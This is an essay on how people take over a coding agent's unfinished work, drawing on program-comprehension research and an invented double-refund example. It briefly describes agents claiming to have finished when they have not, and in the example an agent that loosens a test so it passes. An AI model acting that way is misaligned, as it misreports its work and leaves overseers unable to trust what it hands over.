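# Can a Person Take Over an AI Agent's Half-Finished Software Task?

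## What taking over an agent's unfinished work involves

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results with little human input. Examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor Agent. Agents often stop before a task is complete. They may run out of time or money or hit an obstacle, or a person may halt them because the work is going badly. An agent may also report that it has finished when it has not. Someone then has to decide what to do with the half-changed software.

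KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, use "takeover" to mean one agent inheriting another's interrupted task. The term can also cover a person who continues a task from the state in which an agent left it. Programmers have long inherited one another's unfinished code, but they could often ask the colleague who wrote it. After an agent's run, they have the files and whatever record the run produced.

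### What an agent does and what it leaves

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call and details such as the current folder. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The agent reads, edits, tests and revises by repeating this cycle, which can run hundreds of times for a single request. The cycle ends when the model writes a closing message instead of requesting another tool.

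That message only marks the point where control returns to the user. A run ends with such a message whether the agent solved the problem, asked a question or gave a wrong answer.

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who pasted a bug report into Cursor Agent. The agent searched the codebase, described the problem, tried a fix and, after a further prompt, wrote a test and ran it. The developer read through the result, noticed that the agent had wrongly altered a function call, rejected that change and went on to the five others. In the whole study, 19 professional developers used the agent on 33 real issues in projects they had already contributed to, and resolved about half. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable than current models, so the success rate is out of date. The developer's checking is still relevant, although it was easier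 because the project was familiar, the agent worked in plain view and there were only six changes to read.

When an agent stops, it leaves mainly a set of edited files. Programmers usually read these as a diff, the list of lines added to and removed from the code. The agent may also leave stray files from experiments, a closing summary, and test results, which are less useful if it kept editing after the last test run. It usually also leaves a trace, the full log of its messages, commands, edits and results. KC and Budathoki say such work is hard to continue when it has unexplained edits, scratch files or hidden assumptions, or lacks evidence that anyone checked it.

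Even the trace has gaps for a human reader. Codex keeps the model's reasoning as a short readable summary alongside an encrypted version. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces the earlier history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. The model can use that item in its next call, but a person taking over the task cannot read it, so they cannot see everything the agent was working from at the end.

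It is also not obvious how far along the work is. KC and Budathoki ran an agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real past software issues with tests attached. They froze the code at fixed moments, such as the first edit to the source code or the first test result after it, which gave them 181 stopping points. At 110 of these, the task still needed completing. At 61, about a third, the code already solved the task, so a successor who assumed it needed more code would have been wrong and only had to avoid breaking it. At the other 10, the agent had broken something that used to work. Because the researchers chose the stopping points, the proportions may differ for agents that stop on their own.

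### An invented example: the double refund

In an invented example, an online shop's payment service sends refunds through an outside provider. When the provider's reply gets lost on the network, the shop's software sends the same request again, and sometimes the customer receives the money twice. The team asks a coding agent to prevent duplicate refunds. The usual fix is to give each refund an identifier, record it, and refuse any request whose identifier is already on record.

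The agent stops partway, having changed 240 lines across 6 files. Of 43 tests, 41 pass. One of the folders still contains a stray script that the agent wrote to try something out. The agent also weakened one of the passing tests, which originally required exactly one payment call per refund and now accepts one or more.

The serious problem is that the new code calls the payment provider before it records the refund's identifier. The order usually makes no difference. But suppose the service crashes after the money has gone out and before it writes the record. When it restarts and the same request arrives again, it finds no record and pays a second time, which is exactly what the team wanted to prevent. No test stops the service between the two steps, so all 43 could pass with the fault in place. The two failures have a different cause.

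Swapping the two steps is necessary but not sufficient. If the service records the identifier and then crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing and the service refuses every retry. So the record has to start out as "pending", and after a crash the service has to check with the provider whether any pending refund went through before it sends money again. To find that repair, a person has to work out what the code does, in what order, and what can go wrong between steps, which a list of failing tests doesn't show.

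### How often agents finish alone

Agents often need a person to step in on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers without intervention. As reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers making better choices about what to delegate.

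The other 54% of the shorter tasks include some that failed outright and some where a person typed one correction and the agent carried on. The estimate doesn't show how many were takeovers, in which a person opened the files and finished the job. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

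The number of unfinished tasks can grow even as agents' success rate rises. If a team hands over 100 tasks and agents finish 23%, 77 are left. If the team then hands over 200 and agents finish 46%, 108 are left. These task counts are hypothetical, but use is growing quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agent runtime at OpenAI reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Outside OpenAI, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

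### Who steps in, and with what choices

The person who takes over may be the supervisor, who gave the agent its instructions and followed its work, closely or not. Alternatively, it may be a cold reader, who neither directed nor watched the earlier work, such as an outside reviewer or a colleague on call when the refund service malfunctions. A supervisor might remember when the agent loosened the test, but a cold reader has to find the change in the diff and guess the reason.

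A supervisor's advantage over a cold reader depends on how closely the supervisor followed the work. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more at once at some point each week. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so even attentive users would have a high approval rate, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that approval can become a habit. Some supervisors may therefore know little more about the work than a cold reader does.

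Whoever takes over the work has four options. One is to resume, which means keeping the inherited work and finishing it. In the refund case, the service can still refund twice, even with every test passing, if that person takes the tempting route of repairing the two failing tests, deleting the script and merging the code.

The person can instead audit the work, judging whether it is correct and safe without necessarily finishing it. The auditor can reject the work outright. Auditing requires less typing than resuming but just as much understanding, perhaps more, because the auditor has to think about cases that nobody tested.

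Restarting by hand means discarding the six changed files and writing the protection again from scratch. This removes the agent's mistake along with its code, but it also loses any time the inherited work might have saved. The result may be no better, because a person can also put the two steps in the wrong order.

Finally, the person can pass the task to another agent, perhaps with a handoff note describing the state of the work. This takes the least effort up front, but someone still has to decide at the end whether to trust a diff they did not write, which now contains two agents' edits. In practice people will mix these approaches, and a quick audit is the natural way to choose between the other three.

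### What counts as doing it safely

Three measures cover most of what matters in taking over the work safely: how long the person takes to reach a correct change, how many new faults they introduce, and how many inherited faults they miss.

None of the three measures is enough alone. Someone who fixes the two failing refund tests in twenty minutes looks fast, but the time should be counted until the whole change is correct, and it isn't yet. Restarting by hand means missing no inherited faults, because none remain, but it may take two days and introduce three new faults.

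Researchers tend to measure one part of a takeover at a time. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) put small errors into working code, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, then counted how many their participants found and how long they took. Errors planted this way are called seeded faults, and using them comes close to measuring the third outcome directly. KC and Budathoki count a takeover as successful when the final code passes the official tests, which is reasonable for a benchmark with good tests. By that standard, the refund service would count as a success once its last two tests passed, even if the crash remained, because no test covers it.

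The stakes also matter. A missed fault does little harm in a prototype that someone will delete next week, but it can do much more in code that handles payments. One practitioner source reviewed in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) lists payments, authentication, data deletion and database migrations as areas that need especially strong human ownership.

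### Cognitive debt

In that review, Tavantzis and colleagues also define cognitive debt, a term common in discussions of AI-made code, as the gap that builds up between what a person or team understands about their software and what they would need to understand to do their present or future work on it. By this definition, not knowing some part of a system is normal and often harmless, but it becomes debt when the work requires knowledge that nobody has. Oertel and colleagues use a narrower term, "individual cognitive debt", for when one person doesn't understand the system well enough to do a particular task.

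People confuse cognitive debt with technical debt and loss of skill. Technical debt is shortcuts and clumsy structure in the code that make later changes harder. The stray script and the weakened test are technical debt, and someone can remove that debt by deleting the script and restoring the test without learning how refunds work. Loss of skill is a decline in a person's ability to program at all. An engineer with twenty years in payments who opens the agent's 240 lines for the first time has lost no skill, and the code may be tidy. But they still have cognitive debt until they understand the order of the two steps and its consequence.

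Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. Oertel and colleagues note that some apply it to the decline in skill and mental engagement itself. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) reserves it for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of a system. The paper also describes "intent debt", the loss of the goals and reasons behind the code. If nobody wrote down why the refund record exists, that is intent debt, and it makes the team's lost understanding harder to recover.

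Tavantzis and colleagues used 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners, to describe how practitioners see the problem, without estimating how common it is. Experiments, including the one by Oertel and colleagues, give some support to the worry that people understand code less well when AI wrote it. Practitioners say the debt is easy to miss because the code works and the tests pass, so the gap in understanding shows only when someone has to change or explain the code. How much a person needs to understand depends on which of the four options they pick. Keeping the agent's six files and getting the refund right after a crash takes a good deal of understanding, while discarding the files takes hardly any.

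## How programmers build a mental model of code they did not write

To finish or judge an agent's work, a person needs a mental model of it, an understanding of how the program works that lets them predict what a change will do. Someone with a good model of the refund service can say what happens if the provider's reply arrives late, without running the code. Most of the main theories of how people form these models date from the 1980s. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers’ Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, found that research on these models has declined and that its results are scattered. The theories describe how people read code, so they should also apply to code written by an agent, though their creators had only human authors in mind.

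A 1995 survey by von Mayrhauser and Vans, *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, compares six theories of how programmers understand code. In all of them, the reader matches the code against what they already know, forms hypotheses about it, and then confirms, revises or drops those hypotheses. The theories differ mostly in where the reader starts.

### Starting from a guess about purpose

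Ruven Brooks held that readers understand code from the top down. As von Mayrhauser and Vans describe his theory, the original programmer began with a real-world problem, such as keeping enough stock in a warehouse, and translated it into accounting, then arithmetic, then a programming language. The reader has to reconstruct that translation. They begin with a broad guess about what the program does and split it into narrower guesses until each is specific enough to check against particular lines. To check a guess, they look for "beacons", telltale features of the code. For instance, a statement that swaps two values inside a loop suggests that the code sorts something.

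Someone opening the refund change would guess that it blocks duplicates, and therefore that it stores identifiers and compares new requests with them. A function called "already refunded" would be a beacon. Brooks described three ways a guess can fail: the reader can't find code to support it, the same code supports competing guesses, or some code remains unexplained. The agent's stray script would count as unexplained code. The crash fault would cause none of these failures, because the code that stores and compares identifiers is there and does what a reader expects.

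Experts can work this way quickly because they have seen so much code before. Soloway and Ehrlich proposed in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* that experts rely on two kinds of knowledge. "Plans" are generic fragments for standard jobs, such as keeping a running total. "Rules of discourse" are conventions that readers expect authors to follow, such as leaving out code that can never run. Experiments supported this idea, with experts doing significantly better on code that followed familiar plans than on code that didn't.

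Checking an identifier before acting on a request is a plan of this sort, and an experienced payments engineer would recognize it at once. But recognizing a plan can also make a person stop reading too soon. In the plan theory that *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) summarizes, a partial match is enough to bring a plan to mind, and the reader then either looks for the remaining details or assumes them. An engineer who assumes that the code records the identifier before sending the money would miss the agent's error, which is in that step.

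### Starting from the lines themselves

Pennington's own experiments suggested the opposite, at least for unfamiliar code. In one, 80 professional programmers studied very short programs and then answered questions about them. Their error rate was 15% on individual operations, 21% on the order in which things ran, 28% on how data moved through the program, 30% on program states (what is true at a given moment and what happens next as a result), and 34% on what the program was for.

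Pennington concluded that readers first build a picture of what runs and in what order, which von Mayrhauser and Vans call the program model. From it they develop a situation model, which represents the code in terms of the things it deals with. For example, a reader first sees that a line subtracts one number from another, then understands that it reduces the stock by the number of circuit boards sold.

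Pennington's follow-up experiment looks much like a takeover. Forty of the same programmers, those with the highest and lowest scores, received a 200-line program that a Chicago firm was using. They were told that the colleague who maintained it was about to go on vacation and that it needed an urgent change. They studied it for 45 minutes and then answered questions without looking at the code. After a correction for lucky guesses, the stronger group got about 40% wrong and the weaker group about 60%. They would have done better with the code in front of them, but they were professionals with an average of ten years' experience.

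The programmers again did best on the order of events. After they spent up to 30 minutes making the change, they made the fewest errors on data flow and purpose, and their grasp of the order seemed to suffer. This reversal was stronger among those Pennington had asked to think aloud, which suggests that the work itself caused it and not just the extra time. If so, people learn what code is for partly by changing it, and an auditor who only reads the code may miss some of that understanding.

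### Moving between the two

Stanley Letovsky's theory allows for both directions. Readers are opportunistic and go wherever they expect to learn the most for their effort. Their mental model has a layer for the program's goals, a layer for the code that carries them out, and links between the two. Some links dangle because the reader has not yet connected a goal to the code that achieves it. Letovsky also sorted readers' guesses by whether they concern what something is, how the program reaches a goal, or why the author made a choice. In the refund code, a guess about why the test now accepts more than one payment call is of the last kind, and the reader may never be able to confirm it.

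Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the theories into the Integrated Metamodel. It includes top-down guessing, the program model and the situation model, which all draw on a shared store of knowledge, and the reader can switch between them at any moment. A person reading the refund change line by line might notice that it compares identifiers, guess that this blocks duplicates, and look for where the identifiers are stored. If they then meet an unfamiliar block of error handling, they might return to reading line by line.

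This is the most believable of the accounts, since it is hard to imagine anyone reading in only one direction, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost any sequence of steps fits it. The evidence for all the theories came mostly from small programs. Only one of the experiments that von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed used a program of more than 40,000 lines. Researchers have since tried larger ones. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues had thirteen developers spend three hours working out the design of a 54,000-line application.

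### Naur's argument that documents cannot carry a program's theory

Brooks, Pennington and the others study how a reader rebuilds the author's understanding from the text. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that nobody can fully do this. The argument of Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Programming means matching some activity in the world with a program, and continuing to match it as the world changes. It therefore includes later modifications.
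2. To do this well, programmers need a "theory" of the program, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do the thing in question and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.
3. The theory goes beyond the documents in three areas: how each part of the program corresponds to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new demand.
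4. Fitting in a new demand depends on seeing how it resembles something the program already handles. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognizing a face or a tune.
5. So the theory exists only in the people who have it. Newcomers acquire it by working closely with those people, much as they would learn a musical instrument.

Naur supports this with two cases. In one, a team had to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The new team had the full code, extensive design notes and the original team's advice. Several times they proposed major additions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, although the compiler already had facilities for the purpose, which the notes discussed at length. The original team saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers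 later took over the extended compiler without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

The other case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. Programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults using their own knowledge and the annotated code. Groups who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the long-serving programmers solved easily.

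These are anecdotes, and the compiler case supports a weaker claim than the one Naur draws from it. The newcomers overlooked facilities that the notes described, so the case shows that they failed to absorb the notes, not that the authors couldn't have written their knowledge down.

Naur argued that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run and give useful results. He considered rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and warned that an attempt may produce a different theory that conflicts with the code. He preferred to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought more likely to give a viable program than reviving the old one, at no greater cost.

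### When the maker was an agent

Naur describes the theory of a program as something people hold. Taken literally, this means the coding agent never had one, and the 240 lines of the refund change were dead from the start, except to the extent that the supervisor understood them. On a looser reading, the agent had something like a theory while it worked and lost it when the session ended. Either way, the successor has no original team to ask, and Naur's advice would be to discard the six files.

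That goes too far for most takeovers, because an agent usually changes a program that other people still understand. If the team that built the refund service still maintains it, the service is alive in Naur's sense, and only the recent change lacks an owner. When members of that team read the agent's diff, they have the same advantage over outsiders as the compiler's authors, who could see at a glance that a proposed addition didn't fit. Naur's pessimism applies best when an agent wrote the whole program, or when the people who knew it have left.

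The best objection to Naur starts from Ryle's definition, which treats having a theory as being able to do certain things. Suppose an agent in a new session is given the code and the trace of the earlier work. If it can explain each part of the change, justify it and adapt it sensibly to new demands, then it has the theory by Ryle's test, and it got the theory from text. Naur's fourth premise doesn't rule this out, because people can learn to recognize a resemblance from examples without being told a rule, and code is full of examples. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics first took Naur to mean that a program is the material trace of its theory and "bears out" that theory in its structure. Codepoetics decided on rereading that Naur meant nothing of the kind, but the mistaken reading is more useful to anyone inheriting code.

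I'd-be-certain explanations are not the same as true ones, however.

A new session can fluently explain the order of the two refund steps with a reason that played no part in the earlier session's choice. Even when the explanation is correct, the person still has to understand it well enough that they would notice if it were wrong. Given the objection, Naur's "strictly impossible" is too strong, partly because a successor rarely needs the author's whole theory and can manage with one that is accurate enough for the change at hand. But his observation about decay still holds. People who add to a program without grasping its design can make changes that work at first but ruin its structure over the years.

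### Reading everything, or only what the task needs

A successor who reads only part of a program may not get an accurate enough theory of it. In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers as they enhanced a personnel database. Some used a "systematic" strategy, tracing how data flowed through the whole program to learn how it behaved. Others used an "as-needed" strategy, studying only the parts they thought the change would touch. Only the systematic readers made successful changes. According to the researchers, the as-needed readers never learned how the program's parts affected one another, so they didn't notice when their change interfered with something elsewhere.

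The result is clear-cut, but the programmers chose their own strategies, and the better ones may have preferred to read more. The program was also only 200 lines long, according to a later account.

Koenemann and Robertson argued in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* that systematic reading takes too much effort as programs grow. They gave each of 12 experienced programmers one of four changes to make to a 636-line text formatter. None of them read it systematically. On average they looked at less than a third of the lines and never noticed about a quarter of the procedures. They generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the code. Koenemann and Robertson thought that most of these would have become obvious if the participants had been able to run their changes. Since 636 lines is a short program, the study is better evidence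 that experts prefer to read selectively than that program size forces them to.

In *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one engineer who worked on a very large system at a telecommunications company for two years. When fixing bugs, the engineer learned only what the problem required and tended to forget it afterwards. When adding a feature, the engineer studied how all the system's features worked together, and consulted documents and colleagues as well as the code. Singer and Lethbridge concluded that the goal determines the strategy, and that trying to understand millions of lines for a routine fix makes little sense.

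One engineer is weak evidence for a general rule, but the distinction between fixing a bug and adding a feature matters for takeovers because an agent's unfinished work can obscure which one the task is. Two failing tests look like a bug, but protection against duplicate refunds is a new feature that has to work with everything else the service does. A successor who starts from the failing tests will probably read the code as if fixing a bug.

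Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, tested whether systematic reading still helps in a program of 3,600 lines. Thirty-eight computer science students made two changes to a library's lending system, removing book numbers and adding borrowers' email addresses. The researchers classed 22 students as systematic and 16 as as-needed. In the systematic group, 73% got both changes right, compared with 50% of the as-needed group. Median times were similar, at 112 and 107 minutes. The difference in correctness comes from a handful of students and could be chance. These students, too, had picked their own strategies.

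The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they define "systematic" differently. Letovsky and colleagues meant tracing data through the program. Karahasanović and colleagues later used the word to mean getting an overview before editing, whether by reading the documentation, reading the code or running the application. Koenemann and Robertson had all their participants read a summary of the program first, so some of their as-needed readers might have counted as systematic under the later definition. Getting an overview probably helps and is practical for most programs, but tracing everything is practical only for small ones.

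### What a reader can recover from the refund code

The successor can learn much of what they need from the refund code itself, including the order of the two steps and which requests the service refuses. The diff also shows the weakened test.

The reasons for the agent's choices are harder to find. The agent may have loosened the test because a legitimate retry broke it, or merely to make it pass. It may have put the payment first by accident, or because it tried the other order and ran into trouble. The successor can find out only from the trace or from a supervisor who was paying attention. Other facts aren't in the code, the trace or the supervisor's memory. For instance, the successor has to learn from the provider how to check on a pending refund.

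Anyone who knows the order of the two steps, and that services crash, can find the ordering fault without knowing the history. But an as-needed reader could easily miss it, and Letovsky and Soloway identified the reason in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986). They watched six professionals add a command for restoring deleted records to a personnel database program of about 300 lines. The programmers had trouble with "delocalized plans", where the lines that do one job together are scattered across the program.

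One participant used the existing delete routine as a template and came to a line that added one to a count of changes. According to the documentation, the variable held the number of changes made in the session. The participant wondered whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and copied the line. But the program used the count only to decide, at the end of a session, whether to save the database. Undoing a deletion should have lowered the count. The line that would have made this clear was in a routine the participant wasn't looking at.

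That mistake only made the program save more often than necessary, but the same kind of reading could cost money when the code handles refunds. The payment call might be in one file, the code that writes the record in another, and the check for earlier refunds in a third, with each looking right on its own. The successor who follows the two failing tests may open only one of the three, since those tests fail for an unrelated reason. Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when it is plausible, it takes effort to check, and little seems to depend on it. An assumption about the order of two steps in tidy code can easily meet all three conditions.

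Even a reader who opens all three files may learn the order of events but miss its consequences. In Pennington's experiments, the order of events was among the first things people grasped, while questions about program states remained difficult. Understanding the crash requires working out the program's state if the service stops after the payment but before the record. Koenemann and Robertson expected running the code to expose most missed interactions, but it wouldn't help here because none of the 43 tests stops the service at that point.

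A better approach than reading the whole service, and one that takes less work, is to follow a single refund through every file it passes, from the incoming request to the stored record, and to ask at each step what state the customer and the record would be in if the service stopped there. Reading the whole service would not guarantee success if the reader traced only refunds that go smoothly.

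## How long programmers take to understand code and resume interrupted work

Most ordinary programming is mostly reading and thinking, with little typing, as when a programmer traces a refund through every file it passes. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 78 professional developers for two weeks and found that they spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. They spent 24% navigating, for instance by opening files or following links, only 5% editing code, and the rest on other activities.

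### How the field study counted comprehension

The developers worked on seven projects at two outsourcing companies in China. Software on their computers logged mouse and keyboard events in their programming tools, web browsers and document editors during 3,148 working hours. It then sorted the activity by fixed rules. Inspecting a program's output or moving the mouse over a page of text counted as comprehension, while running a search or picking a file from a list counted as navigation. Any pause lasting one second to five minutes also counted as comprehension.

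The rule about pauses makes sense, because people stop typing to think, but it can't distinguish a developer working out what an old function does from one planning the next line of a new one. The 58% therefore includes some time spent composing code, and no doubt some idle time. It also leaves out navigation, though people often open a file to understand it, and counting navigation as comprehension raises the total to about 82%. The one-second threshold matters less. When Xia and colleagues lowered it to half a second, the share rose to 61%, and when they raised it to a second and a half, the share fell to 53%. Two earlier studies, mostly of students, had put the share at 35% and 70%, so "half or more" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

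Developers spent nearly half of the comprehension time in web browsers and only about a third in programming tools. In the browser, they searched for solutions and read about how other people's software behaves. Someone finishing the refund protection would have to do the same, because the instructions for checking on a pending refund are in the payment provider's documentation, not in the agent's six files.

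The recordings date from 2016, and developers who work with agents probably divide their time differently. Still, an agent that did all the typing for these 78 people would have saved them only 5% of their time, unless it also reduced the thinking they had to do.

### Experience and unfamiliar projects

Developers with less than three years' professional experience spent 66% of their time on comprehension, compared with 56% for those with three to five years and 44% for those with more than five. These figures are shares of a working day, so they don't show that a senior engineer would understand the refund change in two thirds of the time a junior needs. Senior developers may have had different work. One experienced interviewee was surprised by the result and thought seniors should need more time for comprehension, since they review code and design systems.

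The same interviewee said that after more than 20 projects, most of them alike, they could predict from a requirements document how the code would look, but that an unfamiliar kind of project would still take them a long time. This fits Soloway and Ehrlich's finding that experts do best with code that follows familiar plans.

The study has little data on people who are new to the code they are reading. One participant had just joined a team and logged 96 hours in the two weeks while getting to know the project, but the researchers removed that person's data as noise. Two interviewees who had led the rebuilding of old systems with little or no documentation said that developers on such work spend more than 90% of their time on comprehension. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but such work is much closer to inheriting code that nobody can explain.

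Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which developers had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Missing or thin comments were a cause in 46% of these sessions, missing or unclear documents in 40%, and uninformative names in 38%. An agent can easily supply comments and sensible names, so its code may avoid some of these delays. But a false comment, such as one stating that the new record prevents duplicate refunds, would speed up the reading and help to hide the fault.

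### The first edit after a break

A programmer who returns to a half-finished task has to regain context before changing anything. Parnin and Rugaber studied this in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* by measuring "edit lag", the time between returning to a task and making the first edit. They analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, 12 of them at one industrial site and the rest volunteers. A new session began after at least 15 minutes of inactivity in the programming tool.

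Among the sessions that included editing, the lag was under a minute in only 10% and over half an hour in about 30%.

At the industrial site, programmers began editing without first moving to another method or class in 91 of 1,213 sessions, or 7.5%. A method is a named block of code that does one job, and a class is a group of methods with the data they share. In another 118 sessions, the programmers looked elsewhere and then returned to the method they had last edited. In the remaining 83%, they made their first change somewhere else.

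Programmers restarted faster when they continued in the method they had last edited. They made their first edit within a minute in 35% of those sessions and within five minutes in 57%. When they went elsewhere first, the figures were 16% and 41%. Seeing the familiar code may have helped them remember what they were doing. Or they may have stopped in the middle of something simple, while those who went elsewhere had finished one piece of work and had to plan the next.

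None of these figures measures how long a takeover takes. Edit lag includes whatever a programmer does before the first edit, and Parnin and Rugaber suspect that programmers spent many of the longest lags debugging. Some programmers may also have been starting a new task instead of resuming an old one, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound on the time needed to resume work. However, the distribution also has a downward bias, because it excludes the nearly one-third of sessions longer than a minute that contained no edit. Some of those programmers may have been reading the code without ever understanding it well enough to change it.

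An early edit can also require little understanding of the code. Someone who inherits the refund work could delete the stray script within a minute of opening the folder. Their edit lag would be among the shortest in the data, but they would still know nothing about the order of payment and record.

The biggest difference is that these programmers were mostly returning to familiar work. They needed to recover their knowledge of why the code looked the way it did, whereas a cold reader must build a mental model from the start. If people who know a project often need many minutes before their first edit, a cold reader will presumably need longer to make an equally well-informed one, but we can't tell from edit lag how much longer.

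### What programmers forget

Programmers lose their grasp even of code they wrote themselves. Krüger (2018) asked 60 open-source developers from ten GitHub projects to estimate how familiar they still were with a particular file, then combined their answers with the projects' change records to test whether a "forgetting curve" applies to code. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of the 1880s, in which forgetting was fast at first and then slowed.

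Krüger also considered three things that might affect how familiar a developer remains with a file: how often they edited it, how much of its code is their own, and whether they keep track of changes to it. A supervisor who lets an agent do the work has made none of the edits and written none of the new lines. Of the three, the supervisor can only keep track of changes, which is hard with several agents running at once.

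The survey relied on developers' own estimates of their familiarity, and such estimates are shaky. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed developers about smaller systems they had worked on, and the developers rated their knowledge lower as they reflected on the system. The developers considered the architecture and the intent behind the code the most important things to remember, and the importance they gave something was related to how accurately they recalled it.

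A supervisor can therefore quickly test their own knowledge before taking over by trying to answer a few specific questions without looking anything up, such as where the service stores a refund's identifier or what happens if it stops just after paying. Someone who feels they know the refund service well may discover in two minutes that they can't answer. The test works less well for intent, because a supervisor may have come up with a plausible reason for the agent's choice themselves and remember it as the agent's.

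### Understanding a function and understanding a system

The amount of code matters too, because it affects how people understand the code as well as how long they take to read it. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. They interviewed 11 experienced software professionals, then surveyed 56, eight of whom they had already interviewed. Nobody can follow every path through a million lines of code the way an expert can with a single function, so people rely on abstractions and concentrate on how the parts connect and how control and data flow between them.

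The interviewees described several levels of understanding. A person with "black-box" comprehension knows what a component does and how to use it, while someone with "white-box" comprehension also knows how it works inside. Levy and Feitelson add "unboxable" comprehension, which covers assumptions and intentions that a reader can't work out from the code and has to get from documents or the original developer.

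In the refund example, someone with black-box comprehension knows that the service is supposed to pay each refund once. White-box comprehension includes knowing that it pays first and records afterwards. Unboxable comprehension includes knowing whether anyone chose that order deliberately and what the shop's other services assume about retries. Projects often lose this last kind of knowledge when a developer leaves. One interviewee described a module whose "philosophy" nobody understood any more. Naur would have called such a program dead, but the interviewee said people could still fix bugs in it.

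Programmers can see some faults only by looking at the whole system. An interviewee explained that you often can't tell from a function alone whether several threads, or parallel strands of a program, can safely run it at once. To see the danger in the refund fault, a reader likewise has to know what the service does when it restarts and how the provider handles a repeated request.

One interviewee, an open-source developer, recommended learning an unfamiliar system by studying a single flow, which supports tracing one refund from start to finish. Others gave newcomers a small bug to fix, so that they learned one part of the system by working on it and then gradually saw how it fit into the whole. This agrees with Pennington's evidence that people learn what code is for partly by changing it. Starting with a small bug is slow, however, for someone who has to repair the refund service today.

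Developers also avoid understanding code when they can. Several interviewees trusted popular libraries because so many people use and inspect them. An agent's 240 new lines haven't been widely used or inspected. Another shortcut is to make whatever changes seem necessary and run the tests to see whether anything broke, which one interviewee called an "automation of understanding". Two others said people don't recommend this. It would fail here because no test covers the crash.

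Levy and Feitelson relied on a small set of opinions, mostly from senior people in Israel, and did not measure how well people understood code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, who watched programmers working on large systems, saw a continuum from understanding snippets to understanding systems, rather than the two separate activities Levy and Feitelson describe. The disagreement matters because most experiments use snippets. If there is a continuum, their results should apply at least roughly to larger programs, but if Levy and Feitelson are right, an experiment on one function may miss most of what makes a system hard to take over.

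### What laboratory experiments can show

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. The median experiment had 34 participants, and just over half of the experiments used only students. In 38, the researchers wrote code for the experiment, while only three used closed-source code from industry. Most asked participants to answer questions about the code, predict its output or summarize it. Three asked them to fix a bug and three asked them to extend the code, including two that asked for both.

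These experiments don't closely resemble a takeover, but the researchers usually had good reasons for designing them that way. Real code varies in dozens of ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a result. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofmeister and others, who wrote versions of short snippets with different styles of names. Professional developers found the planted defect faster when the names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations. The question was narrow, but the researchers could hardly have answered it so clearly using several files of real code.

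The collection also has no experiments on what comprehension leads to. All 95 examined what influences comprehension or what correlates with it. None tested the seemingly obvious assumption behind them, that people who understand code better will change it more safely. Some of the best evidence for that assumption comes from other kinds of studies, such as *Mental models and software maintenance*, by Littman, Letovsky and others, in which only the systematic readers made successful changes.

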